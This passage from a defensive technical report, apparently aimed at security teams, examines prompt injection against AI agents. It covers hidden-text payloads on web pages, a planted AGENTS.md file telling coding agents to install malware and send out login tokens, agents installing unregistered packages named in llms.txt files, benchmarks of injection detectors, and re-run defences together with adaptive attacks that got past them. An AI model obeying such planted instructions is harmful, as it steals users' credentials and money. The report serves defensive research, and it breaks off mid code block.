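| Tiny letters | Font size of one pixel or less | 1,358 |
| A tiny container | Width or height of one pixel or less | 851 |
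| A setting that turns display off | The element's display and visibility settings | 281 |

Many authors combined several methods, so the rows overlap. When the researchers checked, 2,939 injections were still in a page's visible elements or hidden among them, and 92% of these failed at least one test.

That share may be too high, because some of the tests are strict. Accessibility guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 for comfortable reading, but people can often read text somewhat below it. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its payloads as visible plain text, which hidden-text checks would miss. Some of that text was in page footers, where few visitors look.

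Ordinary websites also hide text, including closed menus and descriptions for blind visitors who use screen readers, so an alert for all hidden text would fire constantly. One of Forcepoint's ten payloads used a standard setting for screen-reader text. But hidden text that also addresses an AI is rare and worth investigating.

A company can avoid many of these alerts by removing hidden text before the agent reads the page. The text should come from the page as the browser displays it, because software that only strips out the HTML code often keeps the hidden words and discards the evidence that they were hidden. Removing hidden text would not have blocked the instructions in Zscaler's fake documentation, though, because the page also showed its payment options to human developers.

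### Blocklists and shared indicators

Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler each published a list of the sites they found. Unit 42 also shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange such information to protect their customers. A SOC can block the listed sites and search old agent traces for visits to them.

The lists overlap very little. Unit 42's shares one domain with Forcepoint's and another with Zscaler's, and Forcepoint's and Zscaler's share none. Either there are many more such sites or the firms look in different places, and either way a SOC that relies on one list will miss most of the sites.

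The domain that both Unit 42 and Zscaler reported shows how pooling information can link a seemingly isolated page to a campaign. In March, Unit 42 described it as a single page with instructions for agents to buy running shoes. By July, Zscaler had traced a group of ten GitHub repositories, one of which pointed to the shoe site and another to the fake Python documentation.

Blocking everything on a list would be a mistake. Unit 42's list includes personal home pages and a blog article about accessibility whose author hid a line asking AI systems to print "cabbage" millions of times. Blocking the article would keep a company's staff from reading something useful, while protecting its agents only from a joke. Khodayari and colleagues found that about a fifth of the injections in Common Crawl came from job advertisements, comments and other text that outsiders had posted on someone else's site.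 In these cases, it makes sense to block only the page rather than the whole site.

Payment details are often better indicators. Unit 42 lists three payment links, and Zscaler gives the address of a cryptocurrency wallet. If an agent's payment tool blocks payments to these destinations, the theft fails regardless of which page the agent read or how the attacker worded the payload. The attacker can open a new account, but that takes more effort than rewording the payload.

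Blocklist entries also go out of date at different speeds. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected pages, and 66% of those available had already contained an injection a year earlier. But about a third of the injections in page elements had disappeared by January 2026, three months after the archive saved them. A SOC should recheck its entries regularly instead of deleting them after a fixed time.

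### Attacks that leave nothing to match

Some payloads appear only after a page's scripts run. In the military glasses scam, a script decoded part of the payload after a delay, so a scanner that read only the original code or finished early would have missed it. The script also drew text as an image, which a text search cannot read but an agent that works from screenshots can. Proofpoint expects criminals to place payloads in advertisements as well. A site may show a different advertisement at each visit, so the only reliable copy to check is the one the agent received.

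A payload can also come from the web but take effect as a file on the user's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported in October 2026 that Forever Security had found one in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was called AGENTS.md, the name coding agents look for to find a project's instructions. It was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions for the agent to install malware and send out login tokens. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company could not establish the file's origin but suspects that a compromised website made the browser save it. Web blocklists would help only if they already included that site.

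The clearest evidence of agents acting on bad instructions from the web involved no injection phrases or hidden text. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, an August 2026 article on a Bosnian news site, describes an Israeli study of 8,265 llms.txt files, which companies publish to help AI agents understand their websites. The researchers found 120 files with risky instructions, including commands to install software packages that did not exist. Anyone could register the missing package names and supply the code.

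The researchers registered a few of the names themselves and uploaded harmless code that reported back when it ran. Within an hour, it had run inside a Fortune 500 company, and dozens more reports followed. The agents that installed it included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Someone else registered a missing name from the website of the software company Clerk and used it to distribute real malware, though nobody knows whether it infected anyone.

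The companies had written these instructions in visible text and without meaning any harm. A phrase search or a hidden-text check would have found nothing, and no sensible blocklist would include a company's own documentation. The warning sign was that the package had no owner or had only recently acquired one. A SOC can check for this before it lets an agent install anything.

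## Fifteen injection detectors tested on agents' tool outputs

Detectors are meant to recognise injections that a phrase search would miss, and security teams often choose one by its score on a public benchmark. In October 2026, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents' tools return (*Passing the Test You Trained On*). The detector that scored highest on one benchmark caught 95.1% of the injections there and 2.1% on another, with the same limit on false alarms.

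### From text to a decision

A detector takes text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the score is below a threshold, the application adds the tool output to the agent's context as usual. Otherwise it drops the output, or stops the task and asks a person.

Sheltron, one of the smallest detectors in Liu's test, has 68 million parameters. According to its model card, software first splits the text into tokens and adds markers for where the text came from. The model then turns the tokens into a number, which a standard function converts to a probability. A sample command to upload stored credentials scores 0.9991, above the default threshold of 0.5. The model can read only 1,024 tokens at once, so the application splits longer text into overlapping windows and keeps the highest score. A long web page therefore has more chances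 to cause a false alarm than a short confirmation message.

Raising a detector's threshold lowers both its true-positive rate, the share of injected items it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for Meta's first Prompt Guard model. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flagged 22.8% of injections and 2.9% of harmless text. At 0.99988, it flagged 12.8% of injections and 1.0% of harmless text.

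Jacob and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false-positive rate first and then finding the threshold that produces it. For a rate of 1%, a team can score a large sample of harmless text and pick the value that 1% of the scores exceed, which requires no examples of attacks.

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. Liu gave two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the model would start its answer with "Yes" rather than "No". Unlike most detectors, a judge has information about the task, but these two models have about 100 times as many parameters as Sheltron, which makes them slow and expensive to run on every output.

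### Replaying tool calls

Liu used three benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. BIPIA, from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), contains documents instead of tool calls. Liu used its emails, tables and answers to programming questions, with payloads inserted into them.

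To get tool outputs that were certain to be free of injections, Liu ran the correct calls without a language model or any planted payloads. This produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench.

To get injected outputs from AgentDojo, Liu put an attack everywhere the benchmark lets an outsider write, reran the same calls, and compared each output with the one from the clean run. Liu labelled an output as injected if it had changed and harmless if it hadn't. Liu also tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the payload, but AgentDojo rearranges the line breaks in long text, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Correct detections of that attack would have counted as false alarms.

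τ-bench has no built-in attacks. Liu added them to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write, using 62 payloads from another benchmark, InjecAgent. This produced 584 injected outputs.

### What the detectors caught and what they blocked

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. In the second column, each detector runs at its default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless tool outputs. The other columns give the share of injections caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

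| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
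| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The two judges caught 55% to 57% of injections on AgentDojo and 54% to 78% on τ-bench, but no more than 15% on BIPIA. They did worse than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender on both agent benchmarks, even though the judges' input included the user's request.

A detector's rank on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, the 0.28 could be due to chance. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks.

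The difference matters because people have used BIPIA to recommend detectors. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* found in 2025 that PIGuard caught 96% of BIPIA's email attacks and 94% of its table attacks, and called the detector effective. But the comparison included no harmless emails or tables, only ordinary prompts from a different dataset. A detector that flagged every email and table would therefore have caught all the attacks with no false alarms on emails or tables.

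PIGuard's results on AgentDojo also show why a single overall score can mislead. Researchers often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random injection above a random harmless item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. PIGuard had an AUROC of 0.83 on AgentDojo. At the default threshold, it caught 73.1% of injections but also flagged 20.0% of harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold to cut false alarms to 1%, PIGuard caught almost no injections.

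The 1% figures for AgentDojo are imprecise because Liu's test set has only 195 distinct harmless outputs, each counted once for each of three attacks to make 585. A 1% limit lets a detector wrongly flag only one or two distinct outputs, so a single unusual one can move the threshold a long way. The Llama judge caught 55.3%, with a 95% interval of 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu also set the thresholds using the harmless outputs in the test set, which favours the detectors.

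AgentDojo's attacks are also unusually easy to recognise. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined recorded AgentDojo runs and found at least one of five fixed strings in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. A keyword search for those strings could therefore detect the successful attacks almost perfectly. Horizon-Labs' result on τ-bench is better evidence that a detector works beyond AgentDojo, because the τ-bench payloads came from different authors, although they also came from a published list.

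### Why "Password updated." looked like an attack

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a record whose only field is the message "Password updated." PIGuard gave this output a score of 1.00. If the application dropped the output, the agent would not know that the password had changed, and it might try again or give up before paying the bill.

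One such mistake is enough to spoil a task, so false alarms add up over a run. If a detector flags each harmless output with probability f, independently, the chance that it flags at least one of n outputs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, and the average task has about 3.5 of them. With these figures, the formula gives 71% of tasks blocked, close to the 69.1% that Liu found the detector would block. The chance of a false alarm rises with the number of outputs. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads 20 outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

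The password message contains no instruction, and Liu's tests suggest that its format contributed to the false positive. AgentDojo returns data in YAML, which puts a field name before each value. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. Sheltron accepts a label for the type of source its input came from. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

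These changes take almost no effort, so they are worth trying with any detector that allows them, but they don't make a poor detector effective. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

PIGuard's developers had already tried to reduce a different kind of false alarm. In *InjecGuard*, the paper that introduced the model under its earlier name, Li and Xiaogeng Liu (2024) found that detectors often flagged harmless sentences containing words common in attacks. One detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. Li and Liu gave their own model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it wrongly flagged. They then added 1,000 generated harmless examples containing those tokens to the training data. This helped with ordinary sentences but did not prepare the model for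 a two-word confirmation inside a data record.

Tests on ordinary documents can miss this weakness. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

False alarms were also more common in the outputs that most need checking, those with a field that an outsider could write in. These make up 144 of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs. Liu's figures imply that PIGuard flagged about 42% of them, compared with 20% of the rest. A team that uses provenance labels to screen only outsiders' text will have fewer outputs to check, but its false-positive rate may be higher than the average for all outputs.

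### How much the training data explains

According to Liu, the ranks change because a detector works best on text in the same form as its training examples. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 examples from BIPIA, most of them complete emails, tables or programming answers. Liu tested only with BIPIA attacks that were not in the training data. But those attacks came from the same source, and the benchmark inserts them into the same kinds of document, so the 95.1% is weak evidence of how well PIGuard works on other kinds of text.

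PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent payloads, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried a payload from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried a new one. Only nine payloads were new, so the small difference means little. Still, if memorising a payload's wording were enough to detect it, PIGuard should have caught a much higher share of the outputs with payloads from its training data.

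Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched five of the detector's training datasets and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent payloads. The search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed paraphrases.

The other detectors fit this explanation less well. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent data, yet it caught 95.2% of injections on τ-bench and only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Meta does not mention such data in Prompt Guard 2's model card, but the detector did fairly well on both benchmarks. Most of the fifteen detectors' developers have not published their training data, so Liu could properly check only two of the detectors.

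Kale and Vishwanath (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* by changing the training data and keeping the classifier the same. They studied probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. Researchers usually train probes on runs that contain an attack, using other moments in the same runs as harmless examples. These harmless moments tend to come earlier or later than the attacks and to involve shorter outputs. They found that seven numbers describing only position and length, not content, were enough to separate the two with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

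They then added two kinds of harmless training example: the same moment in a run without the attack, and a notice formatted like the attack. In applications the probe had seen in training, false alarms fell from 59% to 17% on the clean moments and from 95% to 11% on the look-alike notices (medians over six models). The same examples also improved a filter that reads only text.

In new applications, the probe still raised few false alarms but flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the usual data. A company that buys a detector trained on other companies' applications could see a similar drop in detection.

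Adding harmless examples to the training data also helps less when they come from a different source than the text the detector will check. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained detectors on harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but left many on security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold gave their detectors both good overall accuracy and a false-positive rate below 10% on the public prompts. They did not test whether training on prompts from those collections would fix this. Kale and Vishwanath's results suggest that it would help, so a company that can retrain a detector should include its own tools' harmless outputs.

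### Injections that almost every approach misses

AgentDojo's attackers always want the agent to do something, such as send money or forward a file. BIPIA's attackers have a wider range of goals, and Liu used it to look for gaps in detection. In the group that was hardest to detect, the attacker asks the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these attacks. Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector or judge caught more than 20%.

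Many payloads in this group would do little damage, like the request for a poem about corn that Forcepoint found on a public web page. But an attacker could use one to waste a company's computing budget, or to test whether an agent obeys text on a page before trying a more harmful attack.

Another group of attacks changes how the model answers the user's own question, for example by making it reverse the text. Sheltron caught 87% of these, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. The judge's prompt asked about actions and tasks that the user had not requested, and Liu didn't try other prompts, so better wording might narrow the gap. These attacks can be serious, as when a hidden request for approval in a CV changes the answer to a recruiter's question.

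Sheltron and the judge had roughly opposite weaknesses. On payloads that asked for harmful active code, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge 61%. Running both would cover more of the attackers' goals, but each would add its own false alarms.

The three benchmarks also don't test detectors well on false statements, such as the wrong payment details for "Doctor John", so even a perfect score on all three would not show that a detector could catch one.

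All of Liu's attacks came from published benchmarks, and attackers who adapt their payloads to a particular detector would lower these detection rates.

### Ten injections in 100,000 outputs

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 tool outputs a day and 10 of them contain an injection. That number is a guess, but not a low one for web pages, since Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about eight pages per million. With Horizon-Labs' 82.2% detection rate on AgentDojo and a 1% false-positive rate, the daily totals would be

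true alarms: 10 × 0.822 ≈ 8

false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The share of alarms that are real is called the precision. Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula, in which π is the share of items that are attacks, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is 0.0001 and the precision is 0.8%, so an analyst would go through about 120 false alarms for each real one. Catching all ten injections would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, less than a hundredth of the rate Liu used to compare detectors.

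*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits the security researcher Axelsson with showing that rare attacks cause this problem in intrusion detection generally. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that one detector, which examined whole agent sessions, would raise 12 false alerts for every true one even if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

Raising the threshold helps, at the cost of missing more attacks. Jacob and colleagues report how their own detector, PromptShield, performed at several false-positive rates on their benchmark. Applied to the same 100,000 outputs, those rates would give these daily totals:

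| False-positive rate | Injections caught | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 6.5 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.8 | 50 |

At the strictest setting, the company would miss more than half of the injections, and about 10 of every 11 alarms would still be false.

Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.9%, which would mean 900 false alarms a day. That rate is the 95% upper limit for 339 independent outputs (3/339), by the same rule of thumb as for Opus 5's 129 browser tests. The outputs were not fully independent, since they came from 97 tasks that shared many tools, so the real uncertainty is larger. On τ-bench, the same detector flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs.

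Its two best figures also come from different thresholds. The zero is for the default threshold, and the 82.2% is for one that allows 1% false alarms. The detector may catch fewer injections at the default.

A company can measure the false-alarm rate much better on its own traffic. By the same rule, it takes about 30,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is probably below 0.01%. Agents that read 100,000 outputs a day reach that number in about seven hours. Someone would have to check every flagged output, but the team wouldn't need to label the rest, because almost all of them would be harmless.

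### Blocking, alerting or checking again

If the application blocks whatever the detector flags, false alarms interrupt people's work. If the 100,000 outputs came from 5,000 tasks with 20 outputs each, a 1% false-positive rate would cause about 900 tasks a day to lose an output or stop and wait for a person.

The detector would block about eight payloads a day, but the model would have resisted most of them anyway. In Gray Swan's contest, about 3% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the detector would prevent one successful attack about every four days and interrupt some 3,600 tasks in the same period. A bank might accept that for an agent that makes large payments, but few companies would accept it for one that summarises web pages.

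Debenedetti and colleagues found this trade-off in 2024, when they used ProtectAI's detector to check the tool outputs of an agent built on GPT-4o and stopped the agent whenever the detector flagged one. The attackers' success rate fell to 8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 50% to 21%. Some of those stops were correct, because the outputs did contain attacks. But Debenedetti and colleagues also found too many false positives, which is consistent with Liu's finding that ProtectAI v2 would block 69.1% of harmless tasks.

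Sending alerts to the SOC instead lets the agents keep working, but analysts have to deal with the false alarms. At two minutes each, 1,000 alerts a day would take 33 hours, or the full working time of about four people. *The Exclusion Ratchet* cites a study of a real SOC that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 27% came from real but unsuccessful attacks and 0.01% from successful ones. Another 1,000 from the detector would add little to that total, but fewer than 1% of them would involve a real payload, whether or not it had worked. Alerts also arrive too late to stop an agent that acts within seconds of reading a payload.

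A third choice is to send flagged outputs to a slower, more accurate check. Kale and Vishwanath describe this as the usual arrangement in deployed systems and report that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A false alarm from the first filter then triggers one extra check, which takes around a second if a language model does it.

Liu reports that the Qwen judge, at its default threshold on AgentDojo, flagged 6.7% of harmless outputs and 77.5% of injected ones. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, using it as a second check would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 67 and keep about six of the eight true ones. Real systems would probably do worse, because models often misclassify the same text.

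The model that runs the agent could also do the second check, as a separate request. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) compared how 15 models handled injected web pages when carrying out a task and when looking for injections. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, it recognised the page as an attack when asked separately, so such a check would miss the other 26%.

An application can also let the agent read a flagged output but then require approval for actions such as sending a message or making a payment, much as ATLAS recommends once untrusted data enters the context. Users would then not notice most false alarms, because most tasks that only read information never reach a restricted action. This fits Sheltron's model card, which describes the score as a signal for approval systems and tells developers to enforce permissions at the point where the agent acts. In the password example,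 the agent would receive the confirmation and the user would only have to approve the bill payment.

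## Detecting a hijacked agent from its next action

The detectors in Liu's test classify a tool output by what it looks like. Another approach tests what the output makes the agent do. In Yu and colleagues' notation, it checks whether a call C₂ follows from the user's task Tᵤ or only from something in the tool output O₁. PIGuard wrongly flagged "Password updated." as an attack. A test of the agent's next call should let that message through, because it doesn't lead the agent to make a call the user never wanted.

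*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in February and revised in October, describes such a test. The test is counterfactual, meaning it re-runs the agent with one thing changed to see whether the agent would still propose the same call.

### Four versions of one step

After each tool output enters the context, AgentSentry intervenes before the application runs the agent's next call. It restores the agent's state at that point and does dry runs of the model on four versions of the context, recording each proposed call without executing it. A cache supplies the earlier tool outputs, so they stay the same in every run.

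The four versions combine two changes. One replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction to inspect the available material and propose an action. The other replaces the tool output with a cleaned copy that keeps facts such as names and times but contains no usable instructions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange lunch with a colleague, Sarah, on Friday. The agent reads Friday's calendar, where an outsider's invitation asks AI assistants to forward the company's budget file to an outside address. The February version of AgentSentry scores each proposed action 0, 1 or 2, according to how risky it is and how far it strays from the task. The four runs might go like this:

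| User's request | Calendar | Proposed call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Original | Forward the budget file | 2 |
| Neutral | Original | Forward the budget file | 2 |
| Neutral | Cleaned | None | 0 |
| Real | Cleaned | Look up Sarah's address | 1 |

AgentSentry then calculates two effects from the scores, averaging them if it has repeated the runs:

effect of the request (ACE) = real, original − neutral, original = 2 − 2 = 0

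effect of the tool output (IE) = neutral, original − neutral, cleaned = 2 − 0 = 2

The agent would forward the file whether or not the user had asked for lunch, but not if the calendar were clean. AgentSentry raises an alarm immediately if the real run scores above 0 and IE reaches a set threshold. If the calendar were harmless, neither copy would make a call under the neutral instruction, so IE would be 0.

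A second rule looks for slower takeovers. It fits a straight line to each effect over the last few tool outputs and combines the slopes:

R = ½ × (fall in ACE / τ₁ + rise in IE / τ₂)

A fall or rise counts as zero if the line slopes the other way. τ₁ and τ₂ are scaling constants. AgentSentry raises an alarm if R reaches a threshold and the current IE is significant.

Zhang and colleagues trace a similar AgentDojo case, in which a calendar entry diverts an agent that is scheduling a lunch. IE is 1 when the agent opens the mailbox, 2 for each of two email actions, and 0 for the rest of the run. They also define a direct effect, DE, as the last row of the table minus the third, and state that ACE equals DE plus IE apart from sampling error. This is not true in their own trace, where ACE is 0 at the first step while DE and IE are both 1. Neither alarm rule uses DE, so this mistake in the explanation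 doesn't affect detection.

The October version compares the proposed calls, including their arguments, instead of scoring their risk. It also records any consequential call that injected text produced in a neutral run. If the agent proposes exactly that call within the next three tool outputs, AgentSentry treats it as a delayed attack.

### Cleaning the context and continuing

After an alarm, AgentSentry puts the cleaned copy into the context and has the model choose its next step again. In the example, the agent then looks up Sarah's address and arranges the lunch. If the model still proposes a high-impact call, AgentSentry keeps the tool but requires sensitive arguments to come from trusted context or structured data, not from free text an outsider could have written.

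AttriGuard (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a related defence, re-runs the agent once per step on tool outputs rewritten as third-person reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement about what the text says. It blocks any call with no acceptable match in the re-run. The agent normally keeps reading the original outputs. He, Zhu and colleagues also tested a simpler design that skips the re-runs and gives the agent the rewritten outputs instead. The share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, because rewriting also loses details it needs.

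### Results and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, using three types of attack: urgent instructions, text resembling tool documentation, and short commands hidden in data fields. In the February version of the paper, between 26% and 39% of attacks succeeded against undefended agents, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded against agents defended by AgentSentry in either the February or the October version. In the October version, the defended agents completed an average of 76.1% of user tasks while under attack.

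AgentSentry's reported advantage over other defences was much smaller in the revised paper. In the February version, it completed 21 to 34 percentage points more tasks under attack than Task Shield, an earlier action checker. In the October version, it led the strongest competitor by 1.8 to 7.6 points. The February version also reported a false-positive rate of zero for every defence, which was hard to believe because one of them, a text detector, had cut GPT-4o's completion of harmless tasks from 78% to 41%. The October version reports a rate of 2.1% to 5.2% for AgentSentry, or two to five of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks.

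Most of the protection comes from the cleaned copies. In a February test on 560 office tasks, removing them from the comparison let 22.5% of attacks succeed, while removing the trend rule let only 1.1% succeed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat AgentSentry. In long workflows, 11.5% of attacks succeeded, because AgentSentry has to trace a harmful call to its source and the source may no longer be recoverable. In another test, they adapted attacks to AgentSentry's mechanism, and it stopped 17 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be from 1% to 33%. Both failures involved a false recipient, such as the wrong payment details for "Doctor John". The cleaning step had no instruction to remove, so the agent's call didn't change.

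False data may matter more as models improve. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) reported that injected instructions succeeded in only 0.2% of AgentDojo attempts against an agent with no added defence, while false data succeeded in 49.1%. AlignmentCheck, a tool that compares an agent's actions with the user's goal, lowered the success rate of false data only to 45.4%. It allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person.

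Re-running the agent adds computation and delay. The October version of AgentSentry runs each version of the context once. If it reuses the agent's live call as the first run, it needs up to three extra model runs per tool output, plus the cleaning. AttriGuard needs only one re-run per step, but still raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. With Llama, it also doubled the amount of text the agent's model had to process.

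Both defences require control of the agent's loop, because they hold back a call and run the model again. A company that builds its own agents can set this up, but a customer of a hosted assistant such as Copilot would depend on the vendor to do it.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

Suppose the user tells the agent to carry out every request in Friday's meeting notes, where a colleague has asked for the budget file to be sent to the auditors. The agent proposes to send it. It does the same under the neutral instruction, and it has nothing to do when the notes are cleaned. IE is 2, as in the attack, so AgentSentry would raise a false alarm and delete the instructions the user wanted followed.

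The cleaning step takes the user's goal into account, so it might keep the colleague's instruction. But keeping an instruction that an attacker had added to the same notes would then be equally justified. In both cases, the re-runs can establish that the notes caused the call, but not whether the person who wrote them was authorized to instruct the agent.

The AttriGuard paper accepts this limit and treats requests such as "Complete the to-do list in this file" as out of scope. It also excludes attacks that only change the agent's written answer. Together, these exclusions removed 4 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases from its AgentDojo tests. Partial delegation remains in scope. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but an email to Carol should still fail the test.

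Attackers can exploit cases that fall between these. He and colleagues gave an automated attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker succeeded in 6.6% of them with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, whereas MELON, an earlier defence that also re-runs the agent, failed in 82% of cases with Gemini. Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The payload had shrunk to a hint that more information was available there, and following that hint was a plausible part of the user's task.

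Other defences have the same problem as re-runs. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence that marks text as data inside the model, and the only attacks that still succeeded were those where the model had explicit orders to use that data as instructions. Few AgentDojo tasks include such orders. *ActGuard* (2026), which audits actions before they run, also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose 60 user tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties. A defence can score well on AgentDojo by treating every outside instruction as untrusted, so a security team choosing an action checker should ask for results on tasks that include legitimate ones.

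Provenance labels can supply some of the missing information. An agent can reasonably follow a to-do list that only the user can edit. If outsiders can also edit the list, the application could show the user the proposed call and the line that caused it, then ask for approval. He et al. also suggest asking for confirmation instead of blocking the call, to reduce the harm from false alarms.

### Passing on only the needed fields

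In a January 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues try to keep the payload from reaching the agent. Their first module, ParseData, has the model specify what a tool's result should contain before it arrives, including the format and any limits on the values. A model then extracts only those items from the result. To arrange lunch, the agent might need only the start and end time of each appointment, so the description containing the payload would never enter its context.

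This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of a whole email. For long text, a second module called CheckTool gives the tool output to a model and checks whether the output triggers a tool call. If it does, CheckTool either rejects the output or has the model remove the words responsible. The check is a small causal test, similar to AgentSentry's run with a neutral instruction.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo. These are the results for the strongest of their three attacks, which imitates an important message from the user:

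| Model | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| | ParseData | 54.6% | 54.3% | 4.5% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| | ParseData | 38.1% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
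| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| | ParseData | 63.9% | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| | ParseData, then CheckTool | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

The combination stops nearly all attacks, but it also cuts the number of tasks Qwen completes by almost half. ParseData alone is a better choice for most uses. Giving it the full conversation raised Qwen's completion of harmless tasks to 72.2% and cut successful attacks to 1.2%, but made Llama complete fewer tasks. The extra text seems to help models that reason well and hinder the others.

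A format check has the same blind spot as a re-run, because an attacker's email address is still a valid email address.

### What each method could send to a SIEM

ParseData prevents attacks without detecting them. If it extracts three appointment times from a calendar and discards a payload in one of the invitations, the agent's run looks the same as a run with no attack. The SOC gets no alert, so it doesn't search for the same invitation in other calendars, and the attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

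A company could fix this by saving the discarded text and running a detector on it afterwards. The detector wouldn't delay the agent, and a false alarm wouldn't interrupt anyone's task. CheckTool could provide a more direct alert by logging the tool call that an output triggered and the words CheckTool removed. It would have to run before ParseData, which might otherwise remove the payload first. With gpt-oss-120b, that order reduces the completion rate for harmless tasks from 48.5% to 44.3%. Yu and colleagues also found that CheckTool often mistakes normal data for a trigger, especially with Qwen, so many of its alerts could be false.

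AgentSentry could send the SIEM a much more useful record. For the lunch example, it might contain:

```
session:         the ID shared by the whole run
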